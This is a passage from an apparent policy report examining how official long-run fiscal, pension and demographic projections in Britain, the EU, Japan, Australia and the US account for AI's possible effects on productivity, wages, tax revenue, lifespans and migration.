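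GDP could also stay the same if AI replaced half of all employees and none of them found other work, because machines would produce what the workers used to produce. The government would lose tax revenue, and millions of people would also need support. The OBR's illustration covers only revenue, but the OBR lists higher unemployment as a further risk. To indicate the cost, it cites a scenario from its March 2026 forecast in which unemployment peaks at around 7 per cent, instead of a little over 5, and borrowing is £20 billion a year higher on average. That scenario would be a bad recession by recent standards, but it involves far fewer job losses than the replacement of half the workforce.

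The more likely cause of mass substitution is that machines become much cheaper than workers. Firms would then cut prices, produce more or invest more, and GDP would rise. If GDP doubled relative to the baseline and total pay did not change, wages would also drop from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP, but the government would be far richer. The table keeps the OBR's tax rates and wage share and changes only GDP.

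| GDP in 2075-76 (baseline = 100) | Wages (% of GDP) | Tax (% of GDP) | Tax revenue (baseline = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, baseline | 40 | 38 | 100 |
| 100, OBR's illustration | 20 | 34 | 90 |
| 111 | 20 | 34 | 100 |
| 117, as in the higher-productivity scenario | 20 | 34 | 105 |
| 200 | 20 | 34 | 180 |

An economy 11 per cent larger would offset all the lost revenue. In the OBR's higher-productivity scenario the economy is larger still, so combining the two scenarios would leave the government with more money than in the baseline.

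Whether the extra revenue would be enough depends on spending. If pensions, health care and other services grew as fast as GDP, the lower tax share would add 3.8 per cent of GDP to the deficit. The baseline deficit before interest is already about 7 per cent of GDP by 2075-76. If spending grew only as fast as in the baseline, most of the extra revenue could be used to reduce debt. The halved wage share would therefore strain the public finances mainly if the government chose to share the gains from AI through public services, or had to support people who lost their jobs.

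The OBR calls the illustration highly stylised, and isolating one effect is a reasonable way to measure it. But readers could easily mistake the illustration for the OBR's view of what an AI-driven economy would look like. The OBR names AI as a reason for both faster growth and a lower wage share, so a scenario with both would have been more informative than one with either alone.

### Replacing taxes on work

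Governments could change tax rates over the half-century. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), a Brookings Institution primer, consider an even larger fall in labour's share than the OBR does. The OBR cites their work and a Windfall Trust report for the suggestion that governments may need higher taxes on consumption or wealth, or new taxes on the use of AI.

Britain would have a lot of tax revenue to replace. In the baseline, income tax and national insurance contributions, which people pay mainly on their earnings, bring in 18.6 per cent of GDP in 2075-76, or 45 per cent of all government revenue excluding interest and dividends. Value added tax (VAT), the main tax on consumption, brings in 7.3 per cent of GDP, and taxes on inheritances, capital gains, property sales and share purchases bring in 3.1 per cent.

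Taxing the additional profits at 46 per cent, the same rate as wages, would recover all of the missing revenue, 3.8 per cent of GDP, provided the UK could still tax those profits. The OBR warns that they may end up offshore or in parts of the economy that are hard to tax, which is a serious concern for a country that buys much of its AI from foreign companies.

Consumption is harder to move. VAT does not depend on whether a shopper's money comes from a salary or a dividend, so a shift from wages to profits would reduce VAT revenue less. Raising another 3.8 per cent of GDP would require about half as much VAT revenue again. If people's spending did not change, the standard rate would have to rise from 20 to roughly 30 per cent. But owners of capital tend to be richer and save more of their income, and some live abroad, so taxable spending would probably fall as wages did. Unemployed people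 would also pay the higher prices, so the government would have to return part of the revenue to them through benefits.

To raise the whole amount from wealth, the government would have to more than double what it collects from existing capital taxes. A tax on AI use could reach foreign-owned systems whenever British firms used them. But it would raise the cost of the technology that makes the country richer, and officials would have to decide which software counts as AI. None of these taxes is an obvious replacement for income tax, but the table above suggests that replacing it would be much easier if GDP had grown.

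Britain could also bear some of the costs of an AI boom without getting much of the growth. The OBR notes that countries with a dominant position in AI infrastructure might draw capital away from Britain and push up its interest rates. By October 2026, the OBR was reporting that some commentators saw competition for finance from AI investment as one reason for higher government bond yields across rich countries. Other reasons, such as higher energy prices and large deficits, probably mattered as much or more.

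### The October 2026 forecast and the Treasury's position

In October the OBR kept its estimate of the AI effect at 0.2 percentage points a year and its forecast of TFP growth in 2030 at 0.8 per cent, but it found that firms are adopting AI quickly. In September 2026, 30 per cent of British businesses reported using at least one type of AI, twice the share of two years earlier.

Productivity had improved as well. Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, a Resolution Foundation report, use tax data to estimate that output per hour grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7 per cent a year in the two years before. The OBR looked at which industries were responsible, using output per worker:

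| Growth in output per worker a year | 2016–2019 | Early 2022 to autumn 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | −2.0% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |

The OBR is right not to credit AI with the recovery on this evidence. The first two rows are consistent with AI already raising productivity, but hotels and restaurants improved almost as much as professional services, even though they have far less use for AI. Finance barely grew, and Filippucci and colleagues consider more than half of its tasks exposed. Six quarters of industry data are also a poor basis for predicting what AI will do in the 2040s, so they don't justify keeping the long-run scenarios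 narrow.

Since the July projection, the government has announced a reform of the triple lock that stops temporary jumps in the pension from permanently raising it relative to earnings. The OBR expects this to reduce the long-term cost of pensions significantly, although planned increases in state-funded social care may absorb some of the saving. After the reform, pensions would presumably still broadly follow earnings, so the state pension bill would depend heavily on whether AI raised or lowered pay.

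The Treasury leaves the subject of AI to the OBR. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury's own long-term modelling included AI's effect on productivity. The minister, Reynolds (2025, *Fiscal Policy*), replied by pointing to the OBR's reports. Asked separately whether the Treasury would commission an AI impact assessment from the OBR, Reynolds (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) answered that such estimates were for the OBR to judge and that it had discretion over what it published.

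This independence protects the forecasts from ministers who would like a higher growth figure, but the Treasury still has to plan for the results. The OBR tests whether current policy is sustainable, and the government must decide how to tax an economy in which wages make up a fifth of GDP.

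## Pension and ageing projections in the European Union, Japan and Australia

American and British forecasters base their long-run productivity assumptions mostly on past growth, and add little or nothing for AI. Officials in Australia, Japan and New Zealand also use past averages, though over very different periods, while the European Commission assumes that productivity growth in every member state will move towards a common rate. The Australian Treasury says the most about AI. The first chapter of its 2026 report on the next 40 years is about AI, but the Treasury kept the productivity figure it had used since 2022.

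### One rate for the whole European Union

The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* projects public spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education up to 2070. The Commission and a committee of national officials prepare a new edition every three years, using common assumptions so that countries can compare their results. The economic model is in the European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions and Projection Methodologies* (2023). It is a Cobb-Douglas production function, the same type of formula as the OBR's:

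Y = K^(1−β) × (E × L)^β

K is capital, L is labour and E is technology, which multiplies the work of each person. The exponent β is labour's weight and, in competitive markets, the share of income that workers receive.

Suppose AI systems did as much work as all the people in the labour force. The model could represent this by doubling E, which has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. But in the model people would still receive the share β of the larger total, so their wages would rise in step with output. In reality, much of that income might go to the owners of the machines. The formula cannot produce a fall in the labour share unless a forecaster changes β.

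The Commission starts each member state at its own rate of TFP growth and gradually moves them all to a common rate. With labour weighted at two-thirds, a common rate of 1 per cent would eventually give every country labour productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year, while 0.8 per cent would give 1.2 per cent. After 25 years at the higher rate, every EU economy would be about 8 per cent larger than at the lower one.

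The rule is sensible in that nobody knows which countries will lead in 2060, and poorer countries often catch up by adopting technology from richer ones. But it would hide lasting differences in how much countries gain from AI. Filippucci and colleagues, for example, expect AI to add less to growth in Italy than in Britain or the United States. Even if that gap were permanent, it would disappear from the later decades of a projection in which all countries converge.

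The Commission does test large departures from its baseline in health care. The European Central Bank describes a risk scenario in which ageing adds 4.0 per cent of GDP to public spending by 2070, compared with 1.4 per cent in the baseline. In this scenario, costs and coverage become more alike across countries, and demand for care responds more strongly to rising incomes.

The response of health spending to income would matter more if AI made Europe much richer. Suppose that a hypothetical country spends 8 per cent of GDP on health, and that this spending rises by 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income. After fifty years, health would take 9.3 per cent of GDP if annual growth were 3 per cent, and 12.9 per cent if it were 10 per cent. A country that rich could easily afford the extra care, but its government would still have to raise the money.

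The European Commission's timetable also makes it slow to respond to new technology. It released the assumptions for the previous edition, *The 2021 Ageing Report* (2020), in November 2020 and the current ones in November 2023. The next edition is due in 2027, so the current assumptions will be more than three years old when it appears.

### Japan's choice of decades

Japanese law requires the government to test the public pension system against new data at least every five years. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare explains in *検討作業班における議論について（参考資料）* (2023), a set of papers for its expert committee, that the result is a projection and not a forecast, so the review should cover a wide range of plausible scenarios.

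The latest review, from July 2024, has four economic cases. According to *財政検証の前提（2）* (Ogawa, 2024), a beginner's guide from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, they differ mainly in TFP growth, which the committee set partly from projections by Japan's Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *中長期の経済財政に関する試算（2024年７月）のポイント* (2024) gives three rates, each a past average. The exact dates in the table come from slides by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

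| Cabinet Office case | TFP growth a year | Period with this average | Real GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 0.5% | Late 2012 to mid-2020 | About 0.5% |
| Transition to growth | 1.1% | Past 40 years | Above 1% |
| High growth | 1.4% | 1980 to early 1999 | About 2% |

Japan's highest and lowest growth rates are 0.9 percentage points apart, equivalent to well over one point of labour productivity growth. The corresponding gap in the American trustees' projections is 0.6 points. Japan's range is wider because its officials treat a good period and a bad one as separate possible futures, while the American actuaries combine them into one average. But Japan's range still includes only growth rates the country has already had, and none of the three rates is based on an estimate of AI's future effects.

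In the Japanese Cabinet Office's scenarios to 2060, faster growth also requires more people to work. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reproduces three of these scenarios. The economy grows by about 0.2 per cent a year if present trends continue, and by 1.2 or 1.7 per cent if productivity, employment and births all improve. By 2060 it would be about 7 per cent larger in the slowest scenario and 80 per cent larger in the fastest. The share of people aged 65 to 69 in the labour market rises from 51 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2045 in the slowest scenario, while one of the faster scenarios requires 78 per cent.

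Few countries would benefit more than Japan from AI that can do human work. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare expects the population aged 15 to 64 to fall from 75 million in 2020 to 45 million in 2070, while the number of people aged 65 and over falls only from 36 to 34 million. AI able to do most jobs could make up for the loss of 30 million working-age people without any change in births or retirement ages.

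Pensioners would not automatically share in the gains. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare says the pension system's income and spending both follow wages in the long run, so its finances depend mainly on how wage growth compares with price growth and with investment returns. Price growth matters because pensions already in payment follow prices, and investment returns matter because the system has reserves to invest.

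Japan's recent history shows that neither gap is closely tied to technology. The ministry compared its earlier long-run assumptions with average outcomes between 2001 and 2022. TFP and labour productivity grew at rates broadly within the assumed range, though near the bottom of it. In the 2019 review, the ministry had assumed real wages would rise by 0.4 to 1.6 per cent a year, but between 2001 and 2022 they fell by 0.3 per cent a year. Investment returns exceeded wage growth by more than the ministry had assumed.

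A forecaster could therefore have been roughly right about technology and still badly wrong about wages. Japan's weak wages had many causes unrelated to automation, but AI could produce the same combination of rising output, stagnant pay and high returns to capital on a larger scale. Japan's pension reserves would offset some of the damage. American Social Security would have almost no protection, since the trustees expect its reserves to run out in 2034.

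### Australia's AI chapter and its unchanged productivity rate

The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, released in September, covers the economy and the federal budget up to 2065–66. The Treasury expects AI to be "a defining influence on the economy over the next 40 years" and devotes the first 30 pages of the main text to it. The report projects GDP growth of 2 per cent a year, down from 3 per cent over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will grow more slowly and get older. Income per person would rise by 55 per cent over the period, or about 1.1 per cent a year. The budget deficit would widen from 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2036–37 to 1.8 per cent in 2065–66.

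The Australian Treasury assumes long-run productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year. *Treasury Submission to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (2026) explains this choice. Until 2022 the Treasury assumed 1.5 per cent, close to the average of the previous 30 years. It then switched to 1.2 per cent, close to the average of the previous 20 years, because growth had been weak for so long both in Australia and abroad. The submission describes AI's benefit as "potentially very significant, but uncertain", alongside risks such as climate change and trade barriers.

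The previous Intergenerational Report, from 2023, used the same productivity rate, although the Australian Treasury gives AI far more attention three years later. The Treasury's *Paper prepared for briefing to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia* attributed the lower figure to two decades of slow growth and a new assessment of global trends. The technology magazine Information Age, in *Tech alone won't boost Australia's productivity*, summed up the 2023 report's message as AI and robotics barely raising productivity over 40 years.

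Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, criticises this in *The Government is hyping artificial intelligence*, published in The Point. He counts 478 mentions of AI in the 2026 report and 399 of productivity, and notes that the communications minister had declared the week before that "AGI is already here". He argues that productivity growth should be far above 1.2 per cent if machines are about to become as capable as human workers.

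The 1.2 per cent figure does include some gains from AI, however. In Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, Michelle Grattan describes a separate Treasury paper on the economics of AI. The paper puts the current underlying rate of productivity growth at only 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, so reaching 1.2 per cent requires an improvement of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The Treasury expects AI to provide only part of this improvement.

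Its evidence is an estimate by the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. According to Browne, the Commission calculated that AI would add between A$26 billion and A$116 billion to annual GDP after ten years. That is 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of a A$2.7 trillion economy, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. The top of this range would be just enough to lift productivity growth from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The American trustees similarly use AI to support an assumption that recent growth would not justify.

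Browne's criticism applies better to the Treasury's upside scenario than to its central one. In the upside scenario, researchers abroad make rapid progress with AI, Australian firms adopt the results quickly, and productivity grows by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year in the long run. In the downside scenario, AI develops and spreads slowly, and productivity growth stays at its current underlying rate. The last column shows what each growth rate would mean if it lasted 40 years.

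| Scenario | Productivity growth a year | Output per hour after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI upside | 1.5–2% | 13–37% above baseline |
| Baseline | 1.2% | – |
| Downside | 0.5–0.8% | 15–24% below baseline |

The potential gain from AI is at least ten times the loss that the Australian Treasury estimates from certain physical damages if global warming reaches 3°C instead of 2°C. Greg Jericho reports in The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy* that the Treasury puts this loss at 1 per cent of GDP by 2066.

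Yet Australian productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year in both the 1960s and the 1970s, and by 2.3 per cent in the 1990s. Growth in the Treasury's optimistic AI scenario is slower than in any of those decades so, as in the OBR's higher-productivity scenario, AI restores only part of the country's earlier growth. Such a modest gain may be right for software that helps office workers, but the Treasury also says AI could automate a significant share of the non-routine intellectual work that skilled people do, and that its effects on the labour market are likely to be "profound". If AI did automate that much, it would be odd for it to raise productivity less than the reforms and computers of the 1990s did, unless Australian firms adopted it very slowly.

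Businesses may adopt AI slowly. Two-thirds of Australian businesses report using AI in some form, but fewer than one in ten describe their use as significant. Investment is moving faster than adoption. In September, the Australian Treasury (2026) put planned data centre investment at A$150 billion by 2030, about 5 per cent of one year's GDP. As Jericho points out, the Intergenerational Report acknowledges that building data centres will compete with other projects for money and skilled workers.

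AI could also raise the government's borrowing costs before it raises tax revenue. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which adds to global demand for savings. The Treasury thinks households might offset some of this by saving more, because they fear for their jobs or expect advances in AI to lengthen their lives and retirements.

The Australian Treasury notes in its submission to the parliamentary committee that higher productivity growth tends to raise interest rates, though less in an open economy such as Australia's, which can borrow from abroad. Borrowing from abroad limits the rise most when productivity is growing faster only in Australia. If AI raised returns on investment everywhere, world interest rates would rise, and Australia would have to pay them even if its own firms were slow to benefit.

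### Which years should forecasters average?

The choice of historical period can affect assumed productivity growth more than official estimates of AI's effect do. Australia's productivity growth averaged 1.8 per cent a year over the six decades from the 1960s to the 2010s. American pension actuaries use a period of about that length, and if Australia did the same, it would assume 1.8 per cent instead of 1.2. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is three times the OBR's central estimate of AI's effect and would take productivity growth well into the Australian Treasury's AI upside. In Japan, using the 1980s and 1990s instead of the 2010s changes assumed TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points.

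No averaging period is obviously correct. A long average is less affected by an unusual decade because it includes more technological booms and slowdowns, but it responds more slowly if growth has permanently changed. If productivity grew one percentage point faster for ten years, a 20-year average would rise by half a point and a 65-year average by about 0.15 points. An AI boom would therefore show up in the Australian Treasury's average much earlier than in the American trustees', although still only after years of faster growth.

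The Australian Treasury also checks its assumption against those of other countries. It lists long-run rates of 1.5 per cent for Britain, 1.4 per cent for the United States (CBO), 0.9 per cent for New Zealand and 0.8 per cent for Canada, and concludes that its own 1.2 per cent is broadly consistent with them. This comparison can help catch an ordinary mistake, such as assuming that one country will outperform all its peers for 40 years. It is less useful for judging a worldwide change in technology, because if every treasury waits for the others to change their assumptions, they can all be wrong in the same direction.

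New Zealand has since raised its assumption slightly, to 1 per cent. The government's *Annex 2 — Fiscal projections* attributes the increase to revised data and a new 30-year average. It also assumes that government revenue stays broadly stable as a share of GDP, which would be hard to achieve if AI moved income from wages to more lightly taxed profits.

The New Zealand projections leave out economic shocks, "which by their nature are unpredictable". This is reasonable for recessions, because nobody can predict their timing decades ahead and a long-run average already includes the effects of past ones. Advanced AI is different because its arrival would not be part of a cycle that later reverses. Officials may be unable to say when it will arrive, but they could still calculate how its arrival in 2035 or 2050 would affect pensions and tax revenue.

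## Population projections: births, deaths and lifespans without advanced AI

Pension and budget forecasters take their population figures from demographers, who leave AI out more completely than economists do. None of the main official population projections includes a separate assumption about AI. Yet AI could change how long people live, how many migrants rich countries want and when people retire.

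### One year at a time

Official demographers mostly use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives the basic equation, which for a single year is:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + M

The population at the start of the next year is P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + M, where P(t) is the population on 1 January of year t, B is the number of births during the year, D is the number of deaths, and M is the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. Demographers do this calculation separately for men and women of every age.

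Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 70, and 1.5 per cent of them die during the year, leaving 98,500. If 100 more women of that age arrive than leave, the country has 98,600 women aged 71 the following January. Suppose it also has 100,000 women aged 30, who have 9 babies per 100 women. That adds 9,000 children at age zero. The demographer does the same for all other ages, then uses the new totals to project the next year.

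Small changes in death rates add up over the years. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so about 45,000 of 100,000 women aged 70 would live to 90. If a new treatment halved death rates at every age, about 67,000 would. The projection method works equally well with either set of rates, because it only calculates the population that results from them. Projections leave out AI because of how demographers choose the rates.

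### How the United Nations gets its ranges

For each country, the UN fits a curve that relates yearly gains in women's life expectancy to its current level. Gains start slowly, speed up as fewer children die of infections, and slow down again once most deaths come from diseases of old age. Other countries' experience also helps shape the curve. The UN then simulates 10,000 possible futures for each country, each with a slightly different curve and random disturbances. It publishes the average as its central projection and the band containing 95 per cent of the simulated futures as its range.

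This range assumes that the future will vary as much as the past did. The United Nations also limits the long-run gain in each path to about 1.3 years of life per decade. It bases this limit on the highest age at which women die in countries such as Sweden and Norway. That age has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. At that pace, life expectancy would rise by about ten years by 2100. If a treatment added thirty years, life expectancy would almost certainly fall outside all 10,000 paths.

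The UN includes one medical technology by name. In countries with serious HIV epidemics, it assumes that antiretroviral drugs will reach at least 90 per cent of the adults who need them by 2050. Those drugs already exist, and their effect on death rates is known. The UN accounts for future treatments only as part of the general trend in death rates.

The UN projects fertility in a similar way. It assumes that countries with very low birth rates will settle around a long-run level, which it estimates from 39 countries and territories where fertility has already stopped falling. The average for that group in 2100 is 1.62 children per woman, with a 95 per cent range from 1.33 to 1.85. Even without AI, the UN's projections are disputed. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Global fertility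 rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak in 2056.

Migration is the hardest component to project. The United Nations warns that any long-range assumption about it is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". For 32 countries, UN demographers replaced the model's long-run migration rate with their own. They also adjusted the life expectancy curves of 80 countries, lowering 56 and raising 24, including Japan's. The UN therefore already departs from past trends when they give implausible results, though mainly to bring a country's projection closer to its neighbours or its own history.

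### British and American assumptions

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the American Social Security actuaries rely more on expert judgement. The table gives their central long-run assumptions, with the low and high alternatives in brackets. The British figures come from ONS and the American ones from the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). The figures in the last row follow from those in the row above.

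| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.42 (1.22–1.62) | 1.75 (1.40–2.10) |
| Net migration a year | 230,000 (105,000–455,000) | 1.18 million (0.75–1.62 million) |
| Fall in death rates a year | 1.1% (0.5–1.9%) | 0.73% (0.27–1.24%) |
| Years until death rates halve | 63 (36–138) | 95 (56–256) |

Halving death rates at every age adds roughly eight years to life expectancy, because each person then faces the risk of dying that someone eight years younger faced before. In the American central projection, death rates take longer to halve than the 75 years the projection covers.

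Both agencies ask experts what might change the trends, but AI does not seem to have been prominent in the discussion. ONS reports its fertility panel's views on the cost of living, climate change, childcare funding, wars, assisted reproduction and migration. The Social Security Administration lists twenty factors that will affect future death rates, including new drugs, new diagnostic techniques, climate change and "changes in perception of the value of life", but not AI. AI could still affect death rates through new drugs and diagnostics, so its absence from the list matters less than how much progress the actuaries expect.

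### The American revision of 2026

In 2026 the Social Security trustees cut their long-run fertility assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. American fertility had fallen from 2.12 in 2007 to about 1.6, and young women were saying in surveys that they expected fewer children. The cut added 0.33 per cent of taxable payroll to the 75-year pension deficit.

The Social Security trustees' new fertility figure still assumes a recovery. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.53 children per woman from 2035. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* quotes a Cato Institute analyst who questions why the trustees' figure is so much higher. If fertility stayed near 1.6, the Social Security deficit would probably grow by about another third of a per cent of payroll.

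Much of this cost arises after 2050, because a child born in 2030 will pay little payroll tax before then. Advanced AI could therefore change the job market before most of the missing children would have entered it. The trustees' calculation assumes that fewer births mean fewer workers and that nothing replaces the lost contributions.

The trustees also projected higher death rates than the year before, which reduced the deficit by 0.09 per cent of payroll. Munnell objects that this change moved the trustees further from two other agencies' projections. The trustees' assumptions imply a life expectancy at birth of 81.7 years in 2056, compared with 82.3 in the Congressional Budget Office's projection and 83.8 in the Census Bureau's. She adds that Americans die younger than people in other rich countries partly because of obesity, and that new weight-loss drugs could narrow the gap.

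The trustees can reasonably reply that they left the long-run rate of improvement unchanged, and that projected death rates rose because the actuaries added newer data, including figures for 2024. Munnell's objection is stronger against the long-run rate itself. The independent technical panels of 2015 and 2019 both recommended assuming that death rates would fall by 1 per cent a year, compared with the trustees' 0.73 per cent.

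Medical experts have sometimes been less hopeful than the actuaries. In a 2016 Johns Hopkins study, researchers and doctors expected deaths from heart disease and strokes among people over 85 to fall by only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year until 2040. The trustees assume a long-run fall of 1.5 per cent a year.

### Is there a limit to life expectancy?

The demographer James Vaupel argued for decades that life expectancy kept exceeding the limits experts predicted. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, published in *Science* in 2002, he and Jim Oeppen looked at the country with the highest female life expectancy in each year since 1840. They found that the record had risen in nearly a straight line, by almost three months a year. If that trend continued, female life expectancy in the leading country would reach 100 by about 2060.

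Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, expected gains in life expectancy to slow. In 1990 he and his colleagues wrote that it was unlikely to pass 85 unless scientists learned to control ageing itself. Saving a baby adds about 80 years, but saving a 90-year-old adds only a few, because another disease soon kills them. For the same reason, a cure for every cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years.

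Olshansky and Vaupel were each partly right. Japanese women's life expectancy also passed Olshansky's limit of 85 shortly after 2000. But it rose only from 84.6 years in 2000 to about 87.1 in 2024, whereas Vaupel's line would have taken the record above 90. The pandemic explains only a small part of the difference. Progress has been even slower elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2023, life expectancy fell from 78.6 to 78.4 years in the United States and rose from 80.9 to 81.0 in Britain, according to Social Security Administration figures taken mostly from the OECD.

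In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. They concluded that radical life extension this century was implausible unless medicine could slow ageing. The data are good evidence that treating one disease at a time brings shrinking gains, but weak evidence about whether AI could help researchers slow ageing.

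### Counting treatments that nobody has invented

Official forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated life expectancy. The Government Actuary's Department's *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026) describes how British projections were too low from the 1980s to the 2000s, when better prevention, drugs and emergency treatment sharply reduced deaths from heart disease. Forecasters then raised their assumptions, expecting similar progress to continue, but it slowed from about 2011 and the projections became too high.

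This record makes forecasters cautious about promised cures. It is also a reason to ask experts about future treatments. The pensions consultancy LCP urged ONS to do so when ONS consulted on its method, warning that Britain might be at a turning point that statistics on past deaths would not show.

ONS consulted a panel of demographers in November 2025. It kept the central rate of mortality improvement at 1.1 per cent a year because the evidence for a change was not strong enough. But it raised the high alternative from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent, explaining that improvement "could be substantially higher than in the principal projection", without naming a cause. This seems a sensible way to treat an uncertain breakthrough. The British range is now much wider than the American one at the optimistic end, although ONS still assumes that improvements shrink steadily after age 90 and stop at 110.

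The American actuaries expect substantial medical breakthroughs, but they don't expect anyone to slow ageing. They note that nobody has verifiably lived past 122 and that the average lifespan has risen much more than the maximum. The Social Security Administration writes that changing the ageing process "may be possible", but that there is "no clear evidence" that it will happen within 75 years.

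The actuaries contrast this with productivity, where they think technology has "no apparent limit". For that reason, they say, extrapolating past trends may make more sense for productivity than for lifespans. But technology without a limit could also push productivity growth well above their narrow range.

The actuaries also expect lifespans to grow more slowly because the country cannot keep increasing its health spending as fast as before. Health spending rose from 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 18 per cent in 2024. That constraint would loosen if AI made the economy much richer or medicine much cheaper, but they do not test either possibility.

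The 2019 technical panel recommended instead projecting causes of death separately for only about twenty years and using a single overall rate after that. Forecasters would not have to guess which diseases researchers will have cured by 2070, but they would still have to choose the overall rate.

In *Calibrating tomorrow*, Britain's Government Actuary's Department does list AI-enabled diagnostics among the innovations that could change life expectancy, alongside obesity drugs and new cancer treatments. It also mentions the claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, but calls such visions highly uncertain. Most claims by AI developers fall somewhere between better diagnostics and thousand-year lifespans.

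### What AI developers claim

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thought people might then live to about 150. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade.

Amodei's two claims imply very different gains in lifespan. If AI delivered 50 to 100 years of progress at the British rate of 1.1 per cent a year, death rates would fall by 42 to 67 per cent, adding roughly 6 to 13 years of life. An average lifespan of 150 would require more than a century's worth of ordinary medical progress. Death rates at every age would have to fall by a factor of more than 400, or people would have to age much more slowly.

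The biological objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt the figure of 150, but it does not rule it out. Some animals live much longer than people, but nobody has shown that a treatment can greatly slow ageing in humans.

Regulation and testing mainly affect how soon new treatments arrive. A new drug typically takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and most fail. Trials of a drug against ageing could take longer, since researchers have to wait to see whether people age more slowly. Regulators also generally approve drugs for particular diseases, and they do not treat ageing as one. Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to measure. A very effective cure for a disease may therefore be quicker to test, but this helps less with showing that someone will live to 120.

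These delays make large gains before 2035 unlikely, but they are a weak reason to leave large gains out of a projection that runs to 2100. Even a treatment that took thirty years to develop and test would arrive well before then.

Even the smaller of the two claims is well outside the official ranges. If British death rates fell by 1.9 per cent a year from today, the highest rate ONS considers, they would be about 25 per cent lower after 15 years. That would add a little over three years of life, about half the low end of the range for Amodei's faster progress. ONS expects a British 65-year-old in 2049 to live about another 21 years if male and 23 if female. Six more years would make a typical retirement about a quarter longer if the pension age stayed the same. The British government has already promised its own employees pensions worth about £1.3 trillion today.

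### Migration and retirement depend on the need for workers

Governments could respond by raising the pension age or admitting more workers, and AI would affect both options. In its latest State Pension age review, Britain used a rule that limits the share of adult life people spend receiving a pension. If the limit were 30 per cent of life after age 20, someone expected to live to 87 would receive a pension for the last 20 of their 67 adult years, starting at age 67. If life expectancy rose to 93, the pension age would rise to about 71.

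That saves money only if people in their late sixties can find work and are healthy enough to do it. If machines did most jobs, many would claim unemployment or disability benefits until their pensions began. People who live longer may not be able to work for longer either. According to the Government Actuary's Department, the average number of years that British women spend in poor health grew from about 19 to 22 over the 2010s. AI would ease the problem if it mainly prevented illness, and make it worse if it kept frail people alive for longer.

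Migration assumptions are based on recent history too. ONS cut its long-run migration assumption from 340,000 to 230,000 a year in its latest projections. According to GAD's *2024-based population projections* (2026), migration drives Britain's population growth until the population peaks at 72.5 million in 2054. The American trustees assume 1.2 million temporary or unauthorised arrivals a year, close to the average since 1999 excluding the 2007–09 recession and the slow recovery.

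Part of that migration happened because employers needed workers. AI that replaced office staff would reduce the demand for foreign programmers and accountants, but rich countries might still want foreign nurses and builders until robots could do those jobs. More people might also want to move to countries that AI had made rich. Nobody can confidently say which effect would be larger, so a wide range makes more sense than a new central figure.

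The fiscal effect of lower migration also depends on what replaces the missing workers. The Social Security Administration estimates that this year's changes to its immigration figures widened the 75-year deficit by 0.21 per cent of payroll. If machines did the work instead, the economy might lose no output, but Social Security would still lose the workers' contributions.

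## Foresight offices and security planners that do consider human-level AI

Demographers and budget forecasters mostly leave advanced AI out of their projections, but other officials in the same governments plan for it. British civil servants have described five futures for 2030, and in three of them AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as most people. A US law from December 2025 requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. This work has had little effect on projections of pensions and public debt, mainly because it describes several futures in words and budget forecasters need a single set of numbers.

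### Britain's five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science advises British ministers and does much of the government's foresight work. In 2023 it consulted more than 50 experts about the most capable AI models and the risks they might pose by 2030. That work led to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which describes five possible futures. To build them, officials took five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes. This produced 32 combinations. Officials discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13.

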